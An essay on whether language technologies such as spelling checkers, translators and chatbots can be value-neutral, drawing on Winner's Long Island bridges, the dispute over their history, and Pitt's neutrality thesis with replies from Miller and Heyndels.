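# Can any language technology be value-neutral? The debate over artifacts and embodied values

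## What it would mean for a language technology to be value-neutral

Language technologies are systems that process human language, such as spelling checkers, speech recognisers, translation systems and chatbots. Researchers call the field behind them natural language processing, or NLP. Their builders often describe these systems as neutral, and critics often reply that no such system could be. Both sides draw on an older dispute in the philosophy of technology about artifacts, which are things, including software, that people make to perform a function. In this dispute, a value is something people hold to be good or worth pursuing, such as safety, fairness or privacy, and a disvalue is its negative counterpart, such as injustice.

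According to the neutrality thesis, artifacts cannot embody values, and only people and their uses of artifacts can be good or bad. The opposing view, that at least some artifacts are value-laden, seems to be the majority position among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* entry. But people use "neutral" in several senses, and much of the dispute over language technology comes from shifting between them.

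### Three systems that people call neutral

A spelling checker compares each typed word with a dictionary, marks the words it does not find and suggests near matches. Someone who calls it neutral probably means that it applies the same rules to every text, whatever its purpose. They might add that a dictionary only records how people spell.

For a translation system, "neutral" usually means that the system adds nothing to the original text. If the original is rude or slanted, so is the translation, and a reader who objects should complain to the author.

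When people call a chatbot neutral, they mostly mean that it does not take sides, say on abortion or an election. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) collects several similar promises that technology executives made about older products. Sundar Pichai of Google told the US Congress that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way", and Elon Musk wrote that Twitter "must be politically neutral" to deserve public trust.

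### Four senses of "neutral"

In the simplest sense, a language technology is value-neutral if it contains no values. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) lists a version of this among the common readings of neutrality, namely that technology merely applies a scientific and value-free view of nature. Phillips-Brown has a more careful version, based on a system's aim. On his account, a system is not neutral if a value outside that aim helps shape what it produces. His example is a photocopier that will not copy banknotes. Its aim is to copy, and protecting the currency is not part of that aim, so it does not copy neutrally.

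Microsoft Word's spelling checker fails the same test in a small way. Longreads (2014), excerpting a *Wired* article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, recounts that Word's makers did not want the program to seem priggish about obscenities or to suggest the correct spelling of a misspelled swear word. They therefore put such words on a list of those that the checker should neither flag nor suggest, which they would not have done if correct spelling had been their only goal.

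A system can also be neutral in the sense that it is equally usable for any purpose. This kind of neutrality has little to do with the values that shaped the design. A spelling checker that reflects many of its makers' preferences might still serve a pacifist and an arms dealer equally well.

Neutrality can also mean treating rival views, or rival groups, evenly, but whether treatment is even depends on what is counted. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that has room to interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and chooses by lottery. If every candidate has the same chance, the probability that a Republican is chosen is four in six. If each party has the same chance, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight. In this case, the newspaper cannot be even between candidates and also between parties.

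In the last sense, a system is value-neutral if the values it contains cancel out. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, describes this as a weaker version of the neutrality thesis that someone could retreat to after giving up the strong one. He doubts that a "calculus of values" makes sense, and doubts that the sum would always be zero if it did. Word's obscenity list could be described as a compromise between a wish not to scold and a wish not to encourage. But the compromise still has an effect, since a writer who types "gorilla warfare" gets "guerrilla warfare", while a writer who misspells a swear word gets no help with it.

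A system can easily be neutral in one of these senses and not in another, as Word's spelling checker shows. Parents, satirists and civil servants can all use it for whatever they like, so on equal usability it does about as well as any tool could. But it did not recognise all names equally well. I Am Not A Typo, a British campaign launched in 2024, tested Word's English (UK) dictionary on the names given to children in England and Wales, and the checker flagged 5,492 of 13,532, or 41 per cent. It flagged Esmae, a name given to 2,328 girls between 2017 and 2021, but not Nigel, which was given to 36 babies (Creative Moment, *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)*, a trade-press report). In Northern Ireland the checker rejected 1,430 of 3,367 names, many of them Irish in origin, as The Irish Times reported in *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect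 filters* (2024). The complaint is about which names the checker recognises, so pointing out that anybody may use it for anything does not answer it.

### The hammer, and why engineers like it

The everyday case for neutrality rests almost entirely on equal usability. Heyndels cites Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. He also cites the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. The slogan that guns don't kill people, which *On Guns and other Devices* attributes to the National Rifle Association, has the same structure. One could defend chatbots in the same way, by saying that the same program can draft a letter of condolence or a scam.

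In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) grants that a hammer can drive nails, kill someone, flatten dough or hold down a pile of paper, and that it is hard to name one effect common to all these uses. But he points out that a critic of neutrality only needs to show that some effects recur across an artifact's central uses, the frequent and accepted ones that explain why people keep making it. A petrol car can serve as a barricade or as shelter from the rain, but it burns fuel and emits pollutants in central uses such as commuting, taxi work and racing.

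Brey also concedes that simple hand tools have the fewest built-in effects, so the hammer is close to the most favourable example a defender of neutrality could pick. He expects more of these effects from artifacts that act without much input from a user, and from those with a fixed setting. By that measure, a spelling checker that only underlines words is fairly close to the hammer. Autocorrect, which replaces the word, would have more built-in effects, and a chatbot that composes whole pages would have more still.

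The hammer picture also comes naturally to engineers. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces it to a common account of design, in which a client or society at large decides what is wanted and the engineer starts work once someone has turned those wants into requirements. If the ends come from outside engineering, the engineer supplies the means, which seem neutral.

According to an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the idea that technology is neutral seems to absolve inventors of responsibility for the ill effects of what they make, and it favours leaving innovation free. Phillips-Brown describes companies' rhetoric of neutrality as a shield against criticism, and cites a report, based on interviews with fifty-one Facebook employees, that the platform's neutrality was "almost like a religious tenet" inside the company. The idea also came up in the 2023 US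 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations and videos favouring ISIS, when Justice Thomas asked about an algorithm that works the same way for pilaf recipes and ISIS videos.

The neutrality thesis can still be correct even though it is convenient to believe, so it has to be judged on the arguments.

### Three claims of different strength

"Technology is not neutral" can mean that artifacts *can* embody values, that *every* language technology does, or that the values a language technology embodies are those of its creators. People often argue for the weakest of these claims and then assume the others.

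That artifacts can embody values is the easiest to establish, because its opponents have committed themselves to so much. Heyndels spells out the neutrality thesis as a claim of necessity: necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values. Write $A$ for "is an artifact" and $V$ for "embodies a value". The thesis is then

$$\Box\,\forall x\,(Ax \rightarrow \neg Vx)$$

and its denial is only

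$$\Diamond\,\exists x\,(Ax \wedge Vx)$$

which says that there could be one artifact that embodies a value. As Heyndels notes, the counterexample need not even be real. Suppose a ministry commissions a phone keyboard that deletes the name of a banned opposition party whenever anyone types it. If that keyboard would embody a disvalue, the neutrality thesis is false, whether or not anyone ever builds it. The defender has to insist that even here everything objectionable lies in the ministry and nothing in the keyboard. The philosopher Joseph Pitt takes roughly that line, since he defines a value as an endorsement, by people, that motivates what they do. So the counterexample works only together with some account of what embodying a value amounts to.

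"No language technology can be neutral" is a far bigger claim. With $L$ for "is a language technology", it is

$$\Box\,\forall x\,(Lx \rightarrow Vx)$$

and no pile of examples will prove it. A thousand biased spelling checkers leave open the possibility that the next one is fine. Heyndels points out that critics of the neutrality thesis can happily admit that some artifacts are neutral. Anyone who goes further, as the mathematician Cathy O'Neil does in writing that "there is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm", needs an argument from something that all the cases share.

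A language technology might fail to be value-neutral because of the human judgement that goes into building it. In *Disembodied Machine Learning*, Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021) argue that data encodes subjective content, that this content determines what a model trained on it can produce, and that developers add their own subjective choices. This argument applies to much of modern NLP but may not apply to a tool that learns nothing from data.

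Phillips-Brown offers a more general argument, which he develops for search engines. Search engines are meant to rank pages by relevance, but relevance has several dimensions. For the query "hurricane", one page might explain in detail how hurricanes form and discuss an obscure storm, while another briefly covers Hurricane Katrina, which far more people have heard of. The first page is more informative, but the second is more salient. The concept of relevance doesn't determine how much weight each dimension should get, and a child who is merely curious about hurricanes has no purpose that would determine it either. The ranking must therefore depend on something other than relevance. Ordering the pages by lottery would not avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose what the lottery treats equally, as the newspaper editors found.

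Translation looks like another case. A system that translates the English "you" into French must produce either the familiar *tu* or the formal *vous*, and the English sentence often does not indicate which. When it does not, the builders cannot decide which to prefer just by being faithful to the original.

Still, Phillips-Brown concludes only that neutrality is impossible for "many—if not most" of the algorithmic systems that affect people's lives. His argument applies to systems whose aim leaves the output partly open, whereas the aim of a program that counts the characters in a file settles nearly everything about its output. Anyone who claims that every language technology embodies values must identify a value in the character counter or explain why it isn't a language technology. Phillips-Brown also shows that outside values help determine what a system delivers, but a defender of the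 neutrality thesis could accept this and still deny that the finished artifact *contains* those values.

The remaining claim, that the values are those of the creators, presupposes that the system has some values and does not follow from either of the other claims. *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its title from a remark by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. "Human values" could include the values of everyone whose writing ended up in the system, but the article's summary refers more narrowly to the people who build and deploy the tool. Attributing the values to builders in particular, rather than to humans in general, requires evidence that the system's values match the builders' own and did not arrive by some other route.

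Language itself is one such route. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that sayings, metaphors and habitual word pairings carry a culture's moral outlook, often without its speakers noticing. A system built from ordinary text could pick up that outlook from people its makers never met.

Plain arithmetic can also produce a result that nobody wanted. Illumin, a University of Southern California magazine, explains that a phone's autocorrect scores each candidate word by multiplying roughly how common the word is by how well it fits the keys that the user touched. A rare name can therefore lose to a common word even if everyone at the company that made the software wanted the name to win. Microsoft likewise calls the message that its product sends by flagging a name "unintended". Yet when Microsoft revised its dictionary after the campaign, the share of names flagged in the campaigners'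 tests fell to 2 per cent, so it evidently could have changed the result earlier. This matters for judging Microsoft's responsibility, but much less for judging whether the old dictionary expressed its values.

### How a language model is made

It is hard to say who created a chatbot, because several groups shape it in turn. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. The model's developers start by gathering a corpus, a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. They then remove duplicates, spam and pages they judge to be poor or harmful.

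In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The resulting model continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant.

In post-training, the developers shape how the model answers by training it on example conversations, on ratings by people or other models of which of two answers is better, and often on written principles about how it should behave.

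Finally, the operator, a business that builds a product on the model, can write instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These might set a tone, limit the model to certain subjects or bar it from discussing politics. The same model can therefore be a chatty shop assistant on one website and a terse legal research tool on another, and users seldom see the instructions.

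## Winner's claim that artifacts have politics

The best-known example of an artifact with a disvalue built into it is the low bridges on Long Island, New York. It comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, later reprinted in a book (Winner, 1986). By "politics" Winner means arrangements of power and authority, which is narrower than values. Still, a bridge that kept poor people away from a public beach would be a good candidate for an artifact that embodies injustice.

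Critics of technology were often told that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, never the technology itself. Winner agreed that this advice corrects people who think technology develops by its own logic and forces society to follow. But he rejected its literal implication that once historians have identified the powerful people behind a machine, they have nothing more to learn from the machine. He argued that a particular design can settle a question that a community would otherwise have to argue about. He also made the separate claim that some technologies require or strongly favour a particular form of power, however people design them.

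### Designs that settle a question

Robert Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses had some two hundred overpasses on the Long Island parkways built too low for twelve-foot buses, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, while poor and Black New Yorkers mostly depended on public transport. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

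Winner's other example of deliberate design is a Chicago factory. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added pneumatic moulding machines to the foundry of his reaper works, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers ran them, the castings were worse and cost more, and the company gave the machines up after three years. McCormick had installed them to get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union, and by then he had succeeded.

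Winner argues that in both cases the design had consequences before anyone put the artifact to its ordinary use. Someone who asks only how people use an artifact, as the defenders of the hammer do, will see cars crossing a bridge and metal going into moulds, and will miss those consequences. The bridges illustrate the point better than the machines do, because a low bridge blocks tall vehicles wherever it stands, while the moulding machines could break a union only in a foundry that had one. McCormick's politics seem to lie in his decision to buy the machines, and hardly at all in how they worked.

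Winner thinks a design can have politics even if its designer meant no harm. In the 1970s disabled Americans campaigned against buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing that shut them out of public life, and he attributes those designs more to long neglect than to anyone's intention.

Winner's most detailed case is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in a single pass, whereas crews of pickers went through a field three or four times. Breeders produced tomatoes tough enough to survive the handling, but they were less tasty. The harvester saved an estimated five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large growers. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late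 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Lawyers for a group of farm workers sued the university, alleging that it had spent public money on research that benefited a handful of private interests. The university denied the charge.

Winner knew of nobody who thought the harvester was a plot, and two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that its developers did not want to concentrate the industry. He still calls the machine an embodiment of a social order, because decades of publicly funded agricultural research had favoured big business. This is a looser sense of "embody" than the one the bridges illustrate. The harvester's price did push small growers out, but a cooperative might have shared one, and cheaper credit might have changed which growers survived. Winner partly concedes this when he says that, in all these cases, a roughly similar device built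 or placed differently could have had very different political results. For him that is a reason to pay attention early, because people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology and less once they have invested money in it, installed equipment and formed habits around it.

### The evidence about the bridges

Winner took the story of the bridges from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges went back to the biography and reports in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the story rests on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said that Moses told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, measured two bridges with his arm and a yardstick and inferred Moses's intent from their height.

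Joerges also has an innocent explanation for the low bridges. Parkways throughout the United States excluded buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles because their planners thought of them as long parks for pleasure driving. The one exception he found was the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses only after a heated debate. American engineers told him that raising the bridges would have been expensive, and that Long Island had good enough transport without it. Black families could reach the island's beaches by railway or by a dense network of ordinary roads. Jones Beach still stayed white, and Joerges concludes that Black families had other reasons to go elsewhere.

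He calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and a structural racist, but maintains that Moses never pursued explicitly racist schemes. That is hard to reconcile with Caro's report, based on different sources, that buses needed permits to enter the state parks and that Black groups who chartered buses found it very difficult to get them. If this is true, it is evidence against Moses, but it also suggests that the bridges were less important, since he would hardly have needed permits if the bridges had kept the buses away.

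In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, measured 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and compared them with 20 on other parkways of the period. He had doubted the story but changed his mind, according to a Washington Post fact check excerpted in History News Network's *Fact Check*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports his average for the Southern State as 107.6 inches eastbound, just under nine feet, with four bridges under eight feet. The Saw Mill Parkway was the highest in his comparison, at 123.2 inches.

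Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western, was unconvinced. In a longer extract from the fact check, in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, he points out that a modern bus is about 118 inches high and needs room to spare, so it could not safely use the Saw Mill either. He did not know how tall buses were in the 1920s. But if they were twelve feet (144 inches), as Winner says, they would not have fitted under the bridges on any of these parkways.

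Campanella's figures give some support to Shapiro's account of what Moses wanted, because the Southern State differs so clearly from the parkways it was modelled on. They are much weaker evidence that a height difference of a foot or so changed who got to the beach. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York at Columbia University, told the Post that Caro was simply wrong and that the bridges were low because of cost. He had heard this from the landscape architect in charge of their design.

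### Whether the politics depend on the reading

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, a reply to Joerges, thought that correcting the history was the wrong response. They believed that nobody was close to establishing Moses's true intentions, and that the story of the bridges was a sort of urban legend that changes with each telling and can never be finally debunked. They hold that artifacts are ambivalent too, so that technology "does and does not have politics". Woolgar had already complained in 1991 that Winner picks out one effect of the bridges and treats it as settled, when other people could describe the effects quite differently.

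In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) answered that he had never offered his version as final. He had wanted to warn teachers about parables and to question Winner's general view of artifacts. In his view, a building's power seldom lies in its shape and mostly lies in the rights people recognise over it, such as who owns it and who may use it. But he insisted on the distinction between things and talk about things. People who have to do something about an actual bridge must negotiate a version of the facts with politicians, experts and users, and he thought an endlessly ambivalent version would usually be impractical and often boring.

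Winner replied to Woolgar in 1993 in an attack on social constructivism, roughly the view that the groups who make, use and interpret a technology determine what it is and does. According to AcaWiki's summary of that paper, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he objected that constructivists say little about the consequences of technical choices and study only the "relevant" social groups. The pickers who lost their jobs to the tomato harvester, for example, had no part in designing it, so a history of its designers could leave them out. Winner also thought that refusing to judge technologies means accepting things as they are. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes him as writing that constructivists had opened the black box, but that what they revealed was "still a remarkably hollow one".

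Separating a bridge's physical effects from its political ones resolves some of this dispute. A tall bus cannot pass under a low bridge, however anyone interprets the bridge. New York City's *Stay off of State Parkways* warns drivers of posted clearances as low as 6 feet 11 inches, and a bus full of high school students has crashed into a bridge on the Southern State. Whether the bridge discriminates against the poor depends on who travels by bus. As Joerges remarks, it also stops luxury coaches. If every poor family in New York had owned a car, the bridge would have kept none of them from the beach. Woolgar and Cooper are right that the height alone does not settle the politics, but there is a fact about who rode the buses in 1930, and historians can look for it.

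### What survives if the story is wrong

If the sceptics are right that Moses built the bridges low for reasons of cost and scenery, then the bridges are not an example of a designer deliberately and successfully building exclusion into a structure. Even if the sceptics are wrong, people who cite the bridges as proof that this happens are relying on one witness for the motive and very little evidence for the effect. Many of them also never checked the story. Joerges collected retellings that wrongly claimed that the parkways were the only roads to the beaches and that Winner himself had discovered the bridges' suspicious height.

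Doubts about the historical record don't support the neutrality thesis, because an imaginary counterexample would refute it as well as a real one. If Moses had given the order and Long Island had no other way to the beach, his bridges would be as good a counterexample as the keyboard that deletes a party's name. Pitt, who locates values only in people, would deny that even these imagined bridges embody an injustice. He would also deny it of the real ones if a signed order from Moses turned up, so the historical record doesn't affect that disagreement.

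Imaginary cases can't show how common embodied politics are. A critic who says that technologies are political as a rule needs many real examples, preferably not chosen for being striking. Winner's remaining examples are real but handpicked. The inaccessible buses and buildings are probably the best of them, because there were so many and anyone could see whom they kept out. In language technology, the test that ran thousands of children's names through Word's spelling checker provides similar evidence. It established which names one product flagged, without anyone having to guess the makers' intentions.

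### Technologies that need a chain of command

In all the cases so far, a different design could have changed the politics. Winner also considers technologies whose politics, in his view, no redesign would much improve, so a society that adopts them also accepts a form of power.

Friedrich Engels argued this way in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. He wrote that cotton mills, railways and ships at sea all depend on people keeping to a timetable and following orders, and that this would still be true after a revolution had handed them to the workers. Winner specifies that "require" in such arguments means practical necessity, as a car requires wheels, and not logical necessity.

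Winner also describes a weaker version, in which a technology is strongly compatible with a political arrangement but does not require it. Advocates of solar power said it was compatible with democracy in this way, because it makes most sense in small, scattered installations that a town can understand and run for itself. They hoped it would affect society at large, whereas Engels was writing about discipline inside the mill.

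The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case. He argues that any regime must control something so lethal through a rigid chain of command, closed to any influence that might make it act unpredictably. With nuclear power, he worried more about the effects on society outside the plant. If reactors came to run on recycled plutonium, terrorists and criminals would have a reason to steal it, which would give governments a reason to guard it with background checks, wiretaps and informers. Winner grants that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, but he fears that once the plants are running, anyone who objects on grounds of liberty will seem unrealistic.

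Claims of this kind are hard to prove because they rule out arrangements that people may never have tried properly. Winner mentions worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Swedish car factories, which others had offered as evidence that large industry can do without hierarchy. He leaves the question open. He is also unconvinced by the optimists about solar power, since he expects its effects to depend on the hardware and institutions that people choose.

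### Whether language models favour centralised control

Language technology in general does not call for centralised power. A spelling checker, for example, needs a word list and an ordinary computer. Large language models are the difficult case, because training one takes so much computing and text. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked Winner's question about them in a series of four essays. *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) begins with George Orwell's idea that tanks lend themselves to despotism because they are complex and expensive, while muskets and rifles are inherently democratic. ChatGPT seemed to Stanley like a tank when it appeared in 2022, but by 2025 he was less sure.

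The argument for the tank is mostly about cost. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train (Stanley, 2025, *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*). Post-training was still far cheaper in 2025, but its cost was growing fast, into the tens of millions. Text is easier to get because the non-profit Common Crawl gives away regular snapshots of the public web, but some valuable text is private. Elon Musk's Grok models, for example, learn from posts on X that no competitor can use.

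On the other hand, if a company publishes a trained model's internal numbers, called weights, anyone can copy them. Developers have also learned to shrink models. *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) describes two of the methods. One is to train a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a large one gives to each possible next word, so that it can skip most of the work of learning them from raw text. The other is to store each weight less precisely, which often does surprisingly little harm to the model's performance. Stanley writes that by late 2024, a consumer laptop could run a model as powerful as GPT-4.

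*Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025) reports that by September 2025 downloadable models had also narrowed the gap to the best closed models but still could not match them. Chinese organisations were releasing the most notable downloadable models. Any such comparison leaves out whatever the leading companies have built but not released, so their real lead may be longer.

This is enough to reject the claim that language models require centralised control in the way the bomb does. The weaker claim, that they are strongly compatible with it, is more plausible for training than for use. Few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier, and small models mostly derive from large ones, so everybody else depends on those few continuing to publish their weights. Once the weights are published, anyone with the hardware can run the model, though they may not bother. Stanley compares this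 to email, which anyone can host but most people get from Google or a couple of other big companies. Winner allowed for technologies that are flexible in some parts and not in others.

Danger could lead to central control even where cost does not. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody can responsibly give an unverified stranger a capability that would materially help in making a pathogen. This is close to Winner's argument about plutonium, although the article opposes centralisation and argues that a free public should choose the trade-offs openly. If downloadable models keep following the closed ones, they will eventually gain any dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model. Police can search for stolen plutonium, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied,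 so a government worried about misuse would want to control the decision to publish. That worry concerns only the most capable models and gives no reason to restrict a translation program.

Control over the weights also determines who can change a model's behaviour. Users quickly found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Stanley recounts that the American search company Perplexity retrained one of the models to remove the censorship. It could do so because DeepSeek had published the weights, and nobody outside the company could have tried this with a closed model. It is not clear how thorough such a repair can be, particularly if a developer removed the unwanted material from the corpus before pretraining, and DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

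## The argument that artifacts cannot contain values

Joseph Pitt, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Virginia Tech, defended the neutrality thesis in a 2014 essay. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Robert Moses had the Long Island bridges built low out of racism. But he argues that the racism was in Moses's mind and that the bridges contain only bricks, stones and pavement.

Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument roughly like this:

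1. If an artifact embodies a value in more than a trivial sense, people can empirically identify that value from the artifact.
2. Nobody can empirically identify a value from an artifact.
3. So artifacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject one of the premises.

Pitt supports premise 2 by challenging the reader to point to the value in the drawings for one of Moses's overpasses. The obvious candidate is the clearance, but that is a distance, and the drawings contain many others, such as the depth of the roadbed. Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them racism and another engineering. He raises the same problem for the finished bridge, asking what colour its values are and how much they weigh.

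Pitt's fallback claim is that artifacts could contain values only in a "trivial sense." He thinks that all human decisions involve values, and building anything takes a great many decisions. If values did pass into artifacts, each artifact would contain so many that singling one out would be arbitrary. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) quote him as saying that he has defended this weaker claim more seriously.

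### What Pitt means by a value

Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs", by a person or group, that motivates action. As a pragmatist, he holds that a value has to affect what people do.

Miller objects that this definition begs the question. Bricks cannot endorse anything and have no motives, so Pitt has ruled out values in artifacts before the argument starts. Costa and Andrade add that Pitt had himself rejected this move, since he wrote that if he merely asserted that artifacts cannot have values, "then I win by default". Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open where values can be. He also doubts that values have to motivate, since someone can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any.

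Heyndels thinks Pitt could answer the mathematics example by separating values that move people to act from values they only appreciate. His own objection is that Pitt has confused an attitude with its object. People endorse values such as fairness and loyalty, but the endorsement is not itself the value. Someone who says that a bridge embodies unfairness does not mean that it contains anybody's attitude.

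Heyndels seems right about this, and the point removes the most direct argument for Pitt's conclusion. However, it does not yet show that a bridge can contain fairness or unfairness, because these have no colour or weight either.

### Whether people must be able to identify an embodied value

Miller rejects premise 1. He thinks Pitt conflates whether a value is present with whether anyone can tell that it is. Miller imagines a blind woman who admires excellence in archery. She collects memorabilia of great archers, so the value affects her life, but she may be unable to recognise a good archer. The archer still embodies excellence. Miller adds that values in technology are often effective because people overlook them. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by may never notice the bars' purpose.

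Heyndels thinks neither example counts against the premise. Empirical identification need not be visual, and a blind enthusiast could learn a great deal from how an archer talks, how steadily she draws the bow and how long she takes to shoot. The premise also does not require that everybody can identify the value. Someone who cannot program could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosted its owner's posts, but a programmer could. The bench bars show only that some values are hard to notice. Miller would need an example of a value that is present but that nobody could find. Heyndels thinks the charge of begging the question is fair but counts against premise 2. If values are endorsements, it is trivially true that nobody will find one in a bridge.

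Heyndels does not endorse premise 1 either, since Pitt never explains who has to be able to identify the value, or how. The problem is worse when evidence has been lost. Suppose that a lexicographer deliberately left a minority's names out of a spelling checker's dictionary, told nobody and died. Investigators could find the gap but could not tell whether it came from malice or carelessness. If the disvalue depends on the malice, it is still there, but nobody can identify it. Pitt could answer that "identifiable" means identifiable in principle, by someone with access to all the facts at the time. That would make premise 1 hard to refute but premise 2 much harder to defend, because he would have to show that no evidence could ever reveal a value.

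### Artifacts as physical structures with functions

Miller also rejects premise 2. He answers Pitt's question about the blueprint by arguing that an artifact embodies the value in a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The depth of a roadbed fails this test because it has an ordinary engineering justification. The clearance of Moses's bridges would also fail if, as some historians believe, he built them low to save money. The imaginary keyboard that deletes the name of a banned party would pass, because the code that deletes the name has no other use.

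Another of Miller's examples is a road sign that warns of danger. A defender of neutrality will say that only the message, not the metal, has to do with safety. Miller replies that the two cannot be sharply separated, since a sign that nobody can read, or one that flashes and distracts drivers, does not embody safety. Heyndels finds this unconvincing, since the defender can agree that a message needs suitable material and still deny that the material embodies anything.

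Heyndels disputes the reply's assumption that an artifact is only a physical object. He adopts the view of the philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers that artifacts have a dual nature, as physical structures and as things with functions that people give them. A broken hammer obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does, so a purely physical description leaves out the fact that it is broken. Likewise, a full account of the voltages in a laptop would not reveal that its spell checker had made a mistake by accepting "teh", because recognizing the mistake requires knowing what the checker is for.

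Heyndels then distinguishes two kinds of function. Aetiological functions explain why an artifact came into existence or why people keep making it. System functions are contributions to a larger system, whether or not they explain the artifact's existence. Either kind can be intended or unintended.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Aetiological function** | Spikes on a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping on it | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, though no member is aware of this |
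| **System function** | A Dutch sea dike contributes to flood control, together with canals and pumping stations | A camera that tracks white faces but not black ones contributes to social inequality |

The intention can come from a user as well as a designer. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to be used to kill people, but that use helps explain why it continued to exist.

Researchers already identify functions of all these kinds. Historians examine what designers wanted, anthropologists study what totem poles do for a group, and testers can measure how often a camera fails on different faces. Heyndels argues that anyone who calls functions unidentifiable has to reject these disciplines and evolutionary biology too, since biologists identify the functions of hearts and beaks.

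The last step goes from functions to values. People can approve or condemn an intention. If the evidence shows that a city installed spikes to keep homeless people off its benches, and that the spikes mostly do this, Heyndels thinks we are justified in ascribing a disvalue to the benches. If an artifact's main use later changed for the better or the worse, its value could change too. Where nobody intended the harm, as with the camera, he says the artifact goes against fairness because it contributes to inequality. Philosophers who tie embodied values to designers' intentions would not extend the argument to the camera.

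### What Pitt could still answer

Pitt could object to Heyndels's source of evidence. The case against Moses came from interviews in a biography, and nobody could have made it by inspecting a bridge. Two identical bridges might have been built low for different reasons, one out of malice and the other to save money. So historians have identified a value from historical records, whereas premise 2 is about identifying it from the artifact.

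But many ordinary properties depend on things outside the object. Miller gives the example of a five-dollar bill. No chemical test of the paper would show that it is worth five dollars, because that depends on what people believe about it, but its worth is still a fact about that piece of paper. Miller even concedes that a gun floating in outer space, far from anyone it could hurt, is value-neutral. If Pitt insists that an artifact contains only what someone could find by examining it in isolation, he must also deny that it contains a function, such as hammering in the case of a hammer.

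His objection is stronger against the step from function to value. A historian can establish that spikes keep homeless people off benches, but not that this is wrong. Costa and Andrade note that some politicians have defended such designs as making a city cleaner and safer. Miller answers that all observation relies on theory. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be a report about water drops behaving oddly near charged plates, and people likewise need moral theories to see values in things. The comparison doesn't help much when two people agree on every fact about a bench but disagree about whether it is cruel.

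Heyndels could fall back on the more modest claim that a dike embodies something people value, whether or not they are right to value it. Investigators can discover that the dike protects people from floods and that people consider safety good, and these two ordinary facts are enough to support the claim. Costa and Andrade doubt that Pitt would accept Heyndels's argument, so they argue instead that people can judge an artifact morally by its goal and how it works, without first deciding whether it contains a value.

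Pitt returned to the subject in a chapter of *Technology Ethics*, an anthology edited by Robson and Tsou (2023). According to Costa and Andrade, he blamed biased face recognition on the programmers, who had trained the algorithms with biased instructions and data. They object, correctly, that fair-minded programmers can also produce a biased system. But Pitt's position does not require the programmers to be prejudiced. He could say that an outcome nobody endorsed reflects a defect, and perhaps negligence, but not a value. He could say this about Microsoft Word's rejection of Irish names and still hold Microsoft responsible. Heyndels also thinks that only human beings can be responsible for what artifacts do, so the two philosophers might blame the same people for Word's dictionary.

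### The problem of too many values

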